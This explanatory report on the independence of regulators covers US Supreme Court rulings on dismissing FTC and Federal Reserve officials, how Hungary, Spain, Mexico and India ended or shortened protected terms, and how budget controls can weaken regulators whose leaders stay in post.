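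Sotomayor's other early examples are weaker. The Sinking Fund Commission, which managed the national debt from 1790, included the chief justice and the vice president, neither of whom the president could dismiss from his main job. But the other three members were cabinet secretaries, whom the president could dismiss at will. Her evidence from 1887 onward is stronger. That year Congress created a railway regulator with for-cause protection, and for more than a century it copied the model in laws signed by presidents of both parties. Roberts gives this practice little weight, noting that in 1983 the Court struck down the legislative veto, which Congress had written into nearly 300 provisions over fifty years.

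Roberts treats *Myers* as the rule and *Humphrey's Executor* as a mistake that the Court had been retreating from for decades. Sotomayor objects that *Myers* decided only that Congress may not give the Senate a veto over dismissals, and that the Court had read *Myers* narrowly in 1935 and again in the 1980s. She argues that *Morrison* applied and expanded *Humphrey's Executor*, and that even in *Seila Law* the Court told Congress that a commission would be acceptable.

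Roberts is more persuasive about what the FTC does. It writes rules with the force of law, judges cases in-house, and sues companies in federal court under some 80 statutes. The Court had already classed each of these activities as executive. Sotomayor replies that the FTC of 1935 could also investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions, and that the Court could have struck down any later powers that went too far. The FTC's 1935 powers show that it has changed less than the government claimed, but they also undermine the Court's statement that year that the FTC exercised no executive power. Slaughter and the dissent defend the rule as it stood after *Morrison*, not that statement.

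Finally, the justices disagree about whether to keep a precedent that Congress has relied on for ninety years. Roberts considers that reliance illegitimate because Congress used the precedent to take power from the president. He quotes a 2001 article by Kagan, then a law professor, which argued that insulating agencies from the president tends to strengthen Congress's control over them. Sotomayor accuses the Court of a "bait and switch", arguing that Congress gave commissions wide powers because the Court had assured it that presidents could not fully control them, and that the president now controls those powers.

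Gorsuch, who joined the majority, shares part of this worry. A president can now direct the communications, securities and trade regulators together, and a company out of favour might withstand action by one of them but not by all three. Congress gave the agencies these powers by simple majorities, but would need two-thirds of each house to take them back over a veto. Gorsuch wants the courts to enforce stricter limits on the powers Congress can give to agencies, which would leave the regulators with less power but still under presidential control.

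Much of the disagreement is about how to read the Constitution's silence on dismissal. If executive power inherently includes dismissal, a statute cannot restrict it, but if the Constitution left the matter open, Congress can decide it when it creates an office. Sotomayor weighs accountability to voters against stability and impartiality, which are also the usual reasons for creating an independent regulator. She points out that the president could already choose the FTC's chair, influence its budget and dismiss members for neglect. The FTC's priorities had shifted under each of the last four presidents while the limits on dismissal were in force, so those limits had not insulated the commission from elections.

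### Why the Federal Reserve is different

In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, whose term runs to 2038. No president had dismissed a governor before. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, a post that lost its protection from dismissal in *Collins*, had published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Trump announced that he would dismiss her if she did not resign. He then sent her a letter that cited possible false statements on mortgage agreements as the cause, whereas Slaughter had been given no cause.

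A district judge kept Cook in office. According to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook*, the judge found that Cook should probably have had notice and a hearing, and that her conduct before joining the board was probably not sufficient cause to dismiss her. The government then asked the Supreme Court to let the dismissal take effect, and the Court refused by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

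Roberts, again writing for the majority, rejected the government's claim that only the president can judge whether there is cause. The president makes the decision, but courts interpret what "cause" allows. The Court also rejected the government's argument that almost any cause would do. It held that the threshold is substantial and depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. The reason must show unfitness for the post, and a wish for a "more congenial" replacement is not enough. Roberts reasoned that without such a test, any misstep could serve as a pretext for dismissal, and governors would keep that in mind when they voted.

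The Court then decided the application on the narrower ground that a law giving an official a fixed term and allowing removal only for cause also entitles her to notice and a chance to reply. The Court had stated this common-law rule in 1901, before Congress created the Federal Reserve. Cook should have received some explanation of the evidence, some way to respond and a deadline for doing so. She was not entitled to a trial, and a short argument with informal proof would have been enough. The Court also confirmed that judges may keep an official in office while they decide whether her dismissal was valid.

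Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the clause itself was unconstitutional, which would have left these rulings with little effect. The majority responded by citing the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and whose directors answered only to private shareholders, and the Second Bank, where the president could appoint and remove just five of the 25 directors. Hamilton had wanted the First Bank to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". His reasoning is an early form of the commitment argument for independent regulators, that people will hold a currency more willingly if the government cannot debase it whenever it is short of money.

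The Federal Reserve is only loosely comparable to the early banks. Private shareholders chose most of those banks' directors, whereas the president nominates all seven Federal Reserve governors, and the modern institution is much more powerful. The Court answered that the test is whether the institution still follows the principle behind the early banks, that monetary policy should be free of political interference. In her *Slaughter* dissent, Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy gets this treatment, and how much the Federal Reserve could change before losing it. The commitment problem also arises in areas such as electricity pricing, but energy regulators have no eighteenth-century predecessor. Justice Brett Kavanaugh put more weight on the economic risk, warning that even brief doubt about the Federal Reserve's status could cause turmoil in the American and world economies.

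Three of the four dissenters objected at least partly to how much the Court had decided. According to a summary of the rulings by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, thought the Court should have ruled promptly on the interim request, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected to its reaching the constitutional question. The majority replied that it had heard argument and deliberated for months.

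Cook may stay in office while she challenges her dismissal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (6 July 2026). When the Court ruled, the press had seen no sign that a criminal investigation into the mortgage allegation was moving forward. The ruling allows the president to try again to dismiss her with proper notice, and a court would then have to decide whether the allegation amounts to cause.

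### What the ruling left open

In *Slaughter*, the Court refused to define the limits of executive power because it thought the FTC clearly fell within them. Roberts allowed that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work. He cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which distinguished investigating and informing, which can assist Congress, from deciding whether to sue someone, which belongs to the executive. The Congressional Research Service notes that his opinion broadly treats an agency as using executive power whenever it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". A government body that only tests products, gives advice or publishes findings, and cannot compel anyone, seems to fall outside that description, although no court has yet had to decide the question.

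The question is harder for inferior officers. In 1886 and again in *Morrison*, the Court let Congress limit the dismissal of some of them, and *Slaughter* did not overrule those decisions. But Roberts's reasoning applies to everyone who acts for the president. Courts may have to decide whether a president can personally dismiss an official appointed by a department head, and whether Congress can still require a reason for the dismissal. Administrative law judges, who hear disputes inside agencies, face the same uncertainty.

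Specialist courts, such as the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, sit outside the ordinary federal judiciary, and their judges have fixed terms. The government argued that these judges raised different questions, and the Court left those questions for another case. Sotomayor doubts that this distinction will last. The majority counted in-house adjudication as one of the FTC's executive powers, and she asks why deciding a tax dispute should be different.

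Ordinary civil servants also have legal protection against dismissal, which rests largely on the Court's nineteenth-century decisions about inferior officers. *Slaughter* did not address them, but the administration is reducing their protection through regulation. Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that moves tens of thousands of jobs, in independent agencies as well as ordinary departments, into a category of policy-related posts outside the usual safeguards.

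Companies may now challenge past decisions by arguing that the agency that made them was unlawfully structured. Paul, Weiss expects courts to decide such claims agency by agency. *Collins* suggests that most challengers will struggle, because they would have to show that the protection from dismissal harmed them. The Court has also usually struck out an invalid dismissal clause and left the rest of the law in place. Roberts said the question of whether Congress would have wanted the FTC at all without independence could wait for a case that raises it.

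### What changed at the agencies

When Trump took office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair on his first day, and the former chair, Lina Khan, resigned within weeks, as outgoing chairs usually do. That left two members from each party. In March, Trump dismissed both Democrats while his nominee for Khan's seat awaited a Senate vote. The nominee joined in April, and another Republican later left. By June 2026 the commission had filled two of its five seats, and the National Law Review notes that both members belonged to the president's party.

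Dismissing Slaughter and Bedoya gave Republicans control of the FTC only slightly earlier than they would have had it anyway. Even with both still in their seats, the Senate's confirmation of the third Republican would have created a three-to-two majority. The dismissals had a larger effect in turning a mixed commission into a one-party commission, which the FTC's party-balance rule did not prevent.

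In 2024 the FTC tried to ban nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, but a federal court in Texas blocked the rule. On 5 September 2025 the commission voted three to one to drop its appeal. Slaughter, who was briefly back under a court order, cast the vote against. If Bedoya had been there, the vote would have been three to two. A minority member could put the case for continuing the appeal on the record, where courts, journalists and Congress might use it, but could not change the result.

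Enforcement also continued. On 25 September 2025 a court entered a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon under a law on online subscriptions, in a case that the FTC had brought in 2023 under its Democratic majority. The settlement shows that the remaining members were willing to finish a case they had inherited, but one settlement is not enough to tell whether the commission became more lenient or chose its targets differently. They were able to finish it because the FTC's rules treat a majority of the members in office as a quorum, which lets two commissioners exercise the same powers as five.

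Trump also dismissed officials at agencies that protect people from discrimination at work and from unsafe products (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). At the product safety commission, the dismissals led to one member holding all of the commission's powers. The effect on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, is harder to isolate. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired it under President Biden, without stating a cause. Four members remained, two of them Democrats, so the commission could still decide cases, which requires a quorum of three.

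Three weeks before Hanson's dismissal, a presidential order required the nuclear regulator to rule on applications for new reactors within 18 months. If the regulator now approves reactors faster, the order, the smaller number of members, and the remaining members' knowledge that they could be dismissed too could all be causes. In 1935 the Supreme Court worried most about the last of these. It is also the hardest for outsiders to observe, because a member who votes differently to keep the job has good reason to hide it.

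### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service sets out several ways for Congress to respond. Congress could take back some of the powers it gave to commissions, split those powers among other agencies or abolish a commission altogether. It could require agencies to follow more procedures before acting, as it already does for new regulations. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees, and Congress could require Senate confirmation for inferior officers who do not now need it.

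Congress could also set a higher quorum or require more than a simple majority of votes. On a commission with a party-balance rule, a supermajority requirement would normally force the president's party to win over at least one opponent. But a president who can dismiss opponents can change the number of people voting, for example by dismissing two members of a five-seat board and leaving three from the president's party who always vote together.

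| What the law requires | Can the remaining three act? |
|---|---|
| A majority of the members in office | Yes |
| Three members present | Yes |
| Two-thirds of the members voting | Yes |
| Four members present | No, until the Senate confirms a fourth member |
| Four votes in favour | No, until a fourth member joins and agrees |

A rule therefore has to set a fixed number larger than the president's share of the seats, because the three allies can satisfy any fraction of those present. Even then, the president chooses the nominee for the fourth seat and could pick a friendly independent. The main check is then the Senate's power to reject the nominee, which is weak when the president's party controls the Senate.

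These rules stop a one-party board from acting but cannot prevent inaction. A president who wants tougher enforcement against a disfavoured industry would have to keep a working board and bargain with its minority, while one who wants a regulator to leave an industry alone could dismiss enough members to break the quorum. The stricter Congress made the rule, the fewer dismissals this would take. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that such rules could leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

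## How can a government end a protected term without dismissing anyone?

A for-cause clause restricts the dismissal of officials, but a legislature can still replace their office with a new one, merge several agencies into one, or change the law on terms and pay. Protected officials may then lose their posts without being accused of anything, or their successors may start with weaker protection. Hungary, Spain, Mexico and India each used one of these methods between 2011 and 2024. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, these methods matter less in the United States than in countries where courts still enforce limits on dismissal.

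### Replacing the office in Hungary

In September 2008 András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor, elected by parliament for six years to check whether organisations obeyed the law on personal data. Under a 1993 law, his term could end early only through death, resignation, a conflict of interest, long incapacity, or a serious failing such as neglecting the job for more than 90 days or lying about his assets. All but death and resignation required a two-thirds vote in parliament.

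Hungary's new constitution took effect on 1 January 2012, and a transitional provision ended the term of the data protection supervisor, András Jóri, that day. A new law replaced the supervisor with a National Authority for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, which took over his open files. The prime minister proposed Attila Péterfalvi as its head, and the president appointed him for nine years. Jóri lost 33 months of his term, and the choice of the head of data protection passed from parliament to the prime minister.

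According to *The Hungarian data protection authority was conceived in sin*, a statement by the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, a research institute had warned ministers that the European Commission would take action. The Commission, which can sue member states for breaking EU law, wrote to Hungary on 17 January 2012. It objected to Jóri's removal and said the new law offered too many ways to end the new head's term early. Hungary amended that part of the law in April, so the Commission's first success was stronger protection for the new head, Péterfalvi. Hungary conceded nothing about Jóri, and in June the Commission took the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

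### Why the threat alone is a breach

The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required national authorities to act "with complete independence". Hungary argued that this covered only their daily work. In its view, who led an authority mattered little as long as nobody told it how to decide its cases, and a state could change the leader when it changed the institution. Hungary added that the change was made at constitutional level, and that Jóri had opposed the new model and did not want to run it.

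The Court had already rejected narrow readings of the phrase. In a 2010 case described in Bloomberg Law's *The Independence of EU Data Protection Authorities*, Germany claimed that its regional authorities needed independence only from the organisations they supervised, not from the state. The Court held instead that the directive excluded any outside influence, direct or indirect. Its 2012 ruling against Austria showed that an authority could fail the test even if it took no instructions. The Austrian authority's managing member was a federal official with a superior, its staff belonged to the Chancellery, and the chancellor had an unconditional right to information about its work.

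The Court extended this reasoning to tenure in *Commission v Hungary* (2014). It reasoned that the mere risk of political influence is enough to hinder an authority. Officials who fear a politician's reaction may adjust their decisions before anyone asks them to, which the Court calls "prior compliance", and an authority that protects a fundamental right must be above suspicion of partiality. If a state could end a term early without following its own rules, the authority would be under threat throughout the term. The Court concluded that a state must let the head of an authority serve the full term unless a ground already listed in law applies.

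None of the grounds for ending a term early in Hungary's 1993 law applied to Jóri. The Court accepted that Hungary could redesign its authority, but the new body had essentially the same tasks as the old one, and Hungary had made no transitional arrangement to let Jóri finish his term. The Commission did not have to show that he had ever softened a decision, which would have been hard to prove.

Hungary's best argument, which went unanswered, was that an official who hopes for a second term also has a reason to please politicians, so the Commission's logic ought to rule out reappointment altogether. Jóri could have stood for one more term, and so could the EU's own data protection supervisor, whose rules the Court cited as a model. The hope of reappointment may influence an ambitious official more than a remote fear that the office will be abolished. Everyone knows the rules on reappointment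 when a term begins, whereas the Hungarian government changed the rules during Jóri's term. But that difference explains why his treatment was unfair better than it explains why fear of abolition threatens independence and hope of reappointment does not.

### What the Hungarian ruling achieved

The Court declared that Hungary had broken EU law. In a case that the Commission brings against a state, the Court does not order a particular remedy. The treaties oblige the state to take whatever measures the judgment requires, and if the state does not, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for fines.

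Hungary argued in its defence that undoing the breach would require removing the new head, Péterfalvi, before his term ended, which would repeat the breach. The Court replied that how Hungary complied was a separate question, and it refused Hungary's request to declare that the ruling left Péterfalvi's position unaffected. Privacy Laws & Business, in *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*, took this to imply that Jóri, the former head, should be reinstated.

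Jóri did not return to office. When the court ruled, he had been out for 27 months and had less than six months of his original term left. Péterfalvi stayed in office, and the government appears to have settled with Jóri by apologising and paying compensation. The government lost the case but still got the change of leader it had legislated for.

### Merging agencies in Spain

In 2013 Spain merged eight regulators, including those for competition, energy, telecoms and railways, into the National Commission on Markets and Competition (CNMC). The government wanted to save money during an economic crisis and to regulate all the network industries consistently. Bernardo Lorenzo, the president of the telecoms regulator, and Xabier Ormaetxea, a member of its board, had taken office in May 2011 for single six-year terms. The law allowed the government to remove them only on listed grounds. Decrees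 of 11 October 2013 ended their terms after 29 months, with effect from 7 October, when the merged regulator opened.

*Towards a higher degree of independence of competition authorities* (Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich, 2017) reports that other regulators' board members lost their seats in the same way, but only these two appealed. It also reports that the Spanish press accused the government of choosing the merged regulator's members for their politics. The merger had a plausible economic purpose, but it also let the government appoint a completely new board. A court would have found it hard to establish which of the two mattered more.

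Since 2009, the EU's telecoms directive had allowed a state to dismiss the head or board members of a telecoms regulator only if they no longer met conditions that national law had set in advance. Spain's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the directive permitted the merger, and whether the merger could justify ending the two terms early.

A government can end members' terms early by merging their regulator with others. In its *Sentencia de 19 de octubre de 2016* (2016), known in English as *Ormaetxea Garai*, the Court of Justice ruled that a state may do this to its telecoms regulator if the new body is competent, independent, impartial and transparent, and if companies can appeal against its decisions. But the state must also make rules to ensure that the members' early departure does not harm their independence and impartiality, and Spain had made none. The Court reasoned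 that if a reorganisation were enough by itself, any board member could face immediate removal for a reason that no law had listed, and outsiders could reasonably doubt the regulator's neutrality.

Even when a genuine reform justifies closing an agency, it does not by itself justify ending the terms of the people who run it. The judgment is less clear about which rules would suffice. Yves Bot, the advocate general who advised the Court, thought the outcome might have been different if Spain had kept the approach of its 2011 reform. Under that law, the presidents of the regulators stayed until their terms expired, and the government appointed new members only once fewer than six of the old ones remained. The law abolished the post of vice-president but let each sitting vice-president finish the term.

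The 2013 law had offered compensation instead. Spain's Supreme Court considered this "clearly insufficient", since nothing had prevented the legislature from letting the two men finish their terms. It rejected the argument that the economic crisis excused the omission. Font i Llovet, Galán Galán and colleagues (2017), in *Notas de jurisprudencia contencioso-administrativa*, agree that money cannot repair the damage, because the public's interest in the regulator's independence is separate from the official's interest in the salary. They also note that neither court defined what a lawful transition must contain. The Spanish court in effect required a full term, whereas the Luxembourg court's wording might allow something less.

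On 19 January 2017 the Supreme Court annulled both decrees and ordered the state to reinstate the two men, with back pay and interest. The ruling, published in Spain's official gazette (BOE, *Sentencia de 19 de enero de 2017*, 2017), allowed for compensation if reinstatement proved impossible. The old telecoms regulator no longer existed, so in September 2017 the men took two of the five seats in the merged body's chamber for supervising regulated industries (CNMC, 2017). Their original terms would have ended that May. Lorenzo remained until January 2025, when a decree recorded that his term had expired (BOE, *Real Decreto 60/2025, de 28 de enero*, 2025).

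Jóri and the two Spanish officials were treated in much the same way, and the Court of Justice ruled against that treatment on much the same grounds. The remedies differed mainly because different parties sued. The Commission sued Hungary and won a declaration that it had breached EU law. The Spanish officials challenged the decrees that dismissed them in Spanish courts, which could annul the decrees and order reinstatement. Even so, the merged regulator supervised telecoms without the two officials for more than three years.

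### Rewriting the constitution in Mexico

Several Mexican regulators had stronger formal protection than any in Hungary or Spain because the constitution guaranteed their autonomy. Commissioners of the competition and telecoms authorities served nine-year terms. A panel examined the candidates, the president nominated from its list, and two-thirds of the Senate had to approve the nominee. For the transparency institute, which could order public bodies to release information, the Senate chose the commissioners and the president could object.

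In February 2024 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico proposed abolishing seven bodies, and his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, continued the plan. The lower house approved the constitutional amendment in November by 347 votes to 128, according to PYMNTS, and the Senate followed. *Diputados dan último golpe a Inai, IFT, Cofece* (Cámara de Diputados, 2024) reports that 21 of the 32 state legislatures had approved the amendment by the time the lower house declared it adopted. The decree appeared on 20 December 2024.

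The governing party, Morena, argued that the reform would remove duplication and use public money more efficiently. The savings were to go to a state pension fund. But the decree, published in Mexico's official gazette, the Diario Oficial de la Federación, as *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (2024), gives no amount, and savings are likely to be modest where a ministry takes over both the work and the staff. The decree transfers employees along with the functions and protects their labour rights in full, and only the commissioners lose their posts.

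| Abolished body | Who took over its work |
|---|---|
| Transparency institute (INAI) | The Anti-Corruption Ministry for the executive; control bodies inside the legislature and judiciary; the electoral institute for political parties |
| Competition commission (Cofece) | A new competition authority |
| Telecoms institute (IFT) | The executive's telecoms department for licences; the new competition authority for market power |
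| Energy and hydrocarbons regulators (CRE and CNH) | The Energy Ministry |
| Council that evaluated social policy (Coneval) | The national statistics institute |
| Education evaluation body (Mejoredu) | The Education Ministry |

Critics said the reform concentrated power and weakened transparency, competition and access to information. *Mexico bids farewell to autonomous agencies* (LatinNews, 2024) lists opposition parties, businesses and civil society groups among them. Their case is strongest where the government now supervises itself. A ministry decides whether other ministries must release documents, and the Energy Ministry regulates a market in which the state owns the largest oil and electricity companies. The critics' case is weakest for poverty measurement, which moved from the social policy council to a statistics institute that remains autonomous under the constitution.

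The transparency institute lost its quorum for several months in 2023 because the Senate had not filled vacant seats. Supporters of the reform could see this as evidence that the institute had stopped working, while opponents could argue that the government had disabled it before abolishing it.

The president now appoints the head of the Anti-Corruption Ministry with the Senate's consent but can dismiss that person freely, like other ministers. The competition authority received more protection. A transitional article of the decree promises it technical and operational independence, its own legal personality and assets, and a separation between the officials who investigate cases and those who decide them. Under laws Congress passed in 2025, the president nominates the commissioners of the competition authority and of a new telecoms regulator, and the Senate confirms them. But ordinary laws,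 rather than the amended constitution, now govern their terms and the grounds for removing them, so a future majority in Congress can change these rules without amending the constitution.

The commissioners had almost no legal route to keep their posts. The constitution had protected their terms, but Congress and the states had amended it by its own procedure. Seven weeks earlier, another amendment had barred the courts from reviewing any constitutional amendment. The reform also deleted the transparency institute's power to challenge laws before the Supreme Court.

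### Changing terms and pay in India

India kept its information commissions but changed the commissioners' conditions of employment. The Right to Information Act of 2005 gives people access to government records, and the commissions hear complaints when officials refuse. The Act originally fixed commissioners' terms at five years, with retirement at 65, and tied central commissioners' pay to that of election commissioners, who earn as much as Supreme Court judges. The president could remove a central commissioner for misbehaviour or incapacity only after an inquiry by the Supreme Court.

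In July 2019 parliament amended the Act to let the central government set the terms and pay of both central and state information commissioners by rule. The government argued that it had always been a mistake to compare them with election commissioners, because the constitution creates the Election Commission, while an ordinary statute creates the information commissions. Opponents replied that commissioners spend much of their time ruling on whether the same government has wrongly withheld information. In October the government issued rules that cut terms to three years. The chief central commissioner's monthly salary stayed at 250,000 rupees, and the other central commissioners' salaries fell by a tenth to 225,000.

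Commissioners already in office kept their existing terms and conditions under the amendment. The rules on removal stayed the same, and the Act still forbids the government to cut a commissioner's pay after appointment. The amendment affects later commissioners and the number of appointments. The central commission can have eleven members, so about 2.2 seats fall vacant each year with five-year terms and about 3.7 with three-year terms. The real difference is probably smaller, since many commissioners are retired civil servants who reached 65 before finishing five years.

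The government also gained the power to set the length of a term before each round of appointments, without asking parliament. It could offer long terms when it had sympathetic candidates and short ones when it did not. A commissioner with a three-year term also has to think about the next job sooner. The Act forbids a second term as an ordinary commissioner but allows promotion to chief commissioner, so a commissioner may still want the government's favour.

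India's amendment would have met much of the standard that Hungary breached, since the people in office served out the terms they had started. The Court of Justice protects a term once a state has set it, but in 2014 it left the length to the state. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, requires terms of at least four years for members of data protection authorities, so a three-year term like India's would now be unlawful for them. Pay has less protection than tenure. Font i Llovet and colleagues cite a July 2016 ruling in which the Court let Italy apply general spending cuts to its telecoms regulator, as long as the cuts did not prevent the regulator from working independently.

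### What the EU treaties add

Whether a protected term survived depended mostly on the rank of the law that protected it. A legislature with a large enough majority can amend even a constitution. Hungary's and Spain's dismissal laws protected terms no better than Mexico's constitutional articles did, but Hungary and Spain were also bound by a higher law.

| Case | Highest protection of the term | What the government changed | Result for those in office |
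|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 2012 | EU treaties and a directive | Constitution and statute | Lost the post; the EU court found a breach |
| Spain, 2013 | EU directive | Statute | Two sued and returned in 2017 |
| India, 2019 | National statute | Statute | Kept their terms; successors got shorter ones |
| Mexico, 2024 | National constitution | Constitution | Lost their posts |

India's commissioners kept their terms because parliament chose to exempt them, not because a court could have forced it to.

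EU law overrides national law, and the Court told Hungary that its constitution could not excuse a breach. Even a government elected by a landslide cannot change EU rules on its own. The strength of this protection varies by field. The Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union require independent supervision of data protection, and changing them takes the agreement of every member state. The independence of telecoms regulators comes from a directive, which a majority of governments and the European Parliament can amend together.

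The treaties protect the heads of national central banks most directly. A state may dismiss a governor only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job, and the governor can appeal straight to the Court of Justice. In 2019 the Court annulled a Latvian decision barring the country's central bank governor from his duties, because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of misconduct. Jóri had no such right of appeal and depended on the Commission to bring his case.

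EU law also lets the Court of Justice step in before the harm is done. In 2018 Poland lowered the retirement age for its Supreme Court judges, which would have forced out more than a third of them. The Commission sued and asked for an interim order, and in October the Court ordered Poland to keep the judges in office. Poland reversed the change within weeks, months before the final ruling went against it in June 2019. Judges have their own protection in the treaties, so a regulator might not get the same help. The case still shows why timing matters, since in Hungary and Spain the final judgments came too late for the officials to finish their original terms.

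None of this applies to a body merely because national law makes it independent. The merger in which Lorenzo lost his post also abolished Spain's competition commission. The commission's members could not have relied on an equivalent EU rule, because the EU did not legislate on the dismissal of competition officials until December 2018. If EU law does not require an independent authority, a government remains free to close the one it created.

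## How can control of the budget weaken a regulator whose leaders stay in post?

A government can cut the money for a regulator's inspections, tests and lawsuits without removing its leaders, so laws on dismissal don't prevent the cuts. How easily a government can do this depends on where the regulator's money comes from, who decides how much the regulator receives, and how much it has already committed to staff and rent.

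### Why a small cut can stop inspections

Suppose a regulator receives 100 units a year. It spends 70 on staff and rent, which it cannot reduce quickly, and 30 on inspections and laboratory tests. If the government cuts the budget by 20%, all 20 units come out of the 30, which removes two-thirds of the money for inspections and tests. In general, if f is the share of the budget that the regulator cannot reduce and c is the share that the government cuts, the cut removes c/(1 − f) of the money for everything else. When f is 0.9, a 10% cut leaves no money for other activities.

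The same cut does more damage in the middle of the year. By the end of June the regulator has spent 35 units on staff and rent and 15 on inspections, which leaves 50. If the government now takes 20, the regulator has 30 left but still owes 35 for staff and rent. It must stop every inspection and find another 5 units, perhaps by sending staff home without pay. Dismissing staff instead takes time and often requires severance pay, and some of the staff are inspectors. The regulator still has the same board, the same legal powers and 80% of its budget, so outsiders may not notice much.

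### Who can cut the money, and how fast

| Where the money comes from | Who can cut it | How fast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The legislature, and the executive after the vote | Within a year | US Federal Trade Commission |
| Fees that the regulator sets and keeps | The regulator itself, or lawmakers who change its statute | Usually a year or more | UK Financial Conduct Authority |
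| Fees that pass through the treasury | The finance ministry or the legislature | Within weeks | Brazil's electricity regulator |
| Central bank money | The regulator's own head, below a cap that the legislature sets | Within a quarter | US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau |
| Multi-year settlement | The government or legislature that agreed it | At the next settlement, or sooner if they reopen it | UK government departments |

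The OECD's view is that the source of the money matters less than how governments set and release it, and these examples fit that view. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the firms it licenses, but Congress still votes each year on how much it may spend. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also charges the firms it supervises, but it sets the fees itself after consulting them and does not need a vote in parliament to spend the proceeds. A body inside a ministry, such as the US AI safety institute, may have no budget line of its own, and its parent can then move money elsewhere without asking the legislature.

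A new majority in the legislature can cancel a multi-year funding settlement. Congress used to approve money for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, so that politicians could not punish stations for their programmes. In July 2025 a new majority cancelled $1.1 billion already approved for the following two years, and the corporation closed.

### What a government can do after the vote

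The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, apportions money by quarter or by project so that agencies do not run out before the year ends. Officials who spend more than OMB has released break the law. OMB can also attach conditions to the money, such as forbidding an agency to spend on a programme until OMB has seen a plan for it. Congress has required OMB to publish its apportionments since 2022. OMB took down the website where it published them in March 2025 and restored it that August, after losing in court.

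Impoundment goes further, because the executive withholds money that Congress has approved. Congress restricted it in 1974, after Richard Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars. A president may now withhold money for 45 days of congressional session while asking Congress to cancel it, and must release it if Congress does not agree. In August 2025 President Trump made such a request for $4.9 billion in foreign aid about a month before the money expired, so it would expire before the 45 days ended. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, considers this tactic illegal. In September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit over the money continued.

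When Congress cancels money it has voted, this is called a rescission. It is open and lawful, but it lets the majority undo the bargain behind a budget. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to pass an appropriation, so the majority must offer the minority something. But a rescission that the president requests under the 1974 law needs only a simple majority.

A hiring freeze leaves an agency's budget unchanged but stops the agency from spending it on new staff. As employees leave, unspent salary money accumulates, and the government can cite it as proof that the agency needs less. Trump froze civilian hiring across the executive branch on his first day back in office in January 2025.

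Several of these tools can be used together at one agency. The Institute of Education Sciences, which collects American education statistics and is not a regulator, went from 192 employees to 22 within a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Cuts Nearly 90% of Federal Education Research Staff* (2026). It then entered the 2027 budget year with $687 million carried over. Senate Republicans proposed keeping its annual funding level while rescinding $20 million that Congress had approved for salaries. A court has yet to rule on whether OMB lawfully withheld the institute's money. In a separate case about the dismissals, a judge called the government's written record "quite literally a paper-thin one" but ruled against the plaintiffs because they lacked standing to sue.

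### White House review of independent agencies

On 18 February 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, that extended several of these controls to independent regulators. The order requires the director of OMB to review how they commit their money and to adjust their apportionments "by activity, function, project, or object" to advance the president's priorities. It also lets OMB forbid an agency to spend on a particular activity, if the law allows.

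Since the 1980s, presidents had required ordinary departments to send important draft rules to OMB for review but had exempted independent commissions. The order also ended that exemption, told the agencies to employ a White House liaison, and made the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on agency staff. It exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

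OMB already apportioned most commissions' money, so the order changed the purpose of that control more than its form. A commission might, for example, vote to investigate an industry and then find that OMB had released money only for other work. The statute gives the decision to the commission's members, but they would have to sue the government to get the money released. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, most commissioners could also lose their seats for trying. The order's effect on particular investigations is hard to measure because a chair who expects OMB to refuse money has little reason to request it.

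### A regulator paid by the central bank

In 2010 Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to regulate mortgages, credit cards, student loans and similar products, and funded it outside the annual appropriations vote. Each quarter the Federal Reserve must transfer from its "combined earnings" the amount the bureau's director decides is "reasonably necessary", up to a cap. The original cap was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted each year for labour costs. The statute also exempts this money from apportionment and states that the Office of Management and Budget gains no authority over the bureau by receiving its financial plans. Constitutional Accountability Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America*, a summary by a legal advocacy group, notes that Congress has long funded nearly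 all financial regulators outside the annual process.

Trade groups for the lenders challenged the bureau's funding arrangement after it restricted payday loans, which are small, expensive loans repaid from the borrower's next wages. An appeals court agreed that Congress had not properly appropriated the money. The Supreme Court rejected that view by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that the Constitution requires only a law that names a source of public money and a purpose for it, and noted that early Congresses let the customs service and the post office fund themselves from their own revenue. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the arrangement let the bureau pay for its own agenda without any control by Congress.

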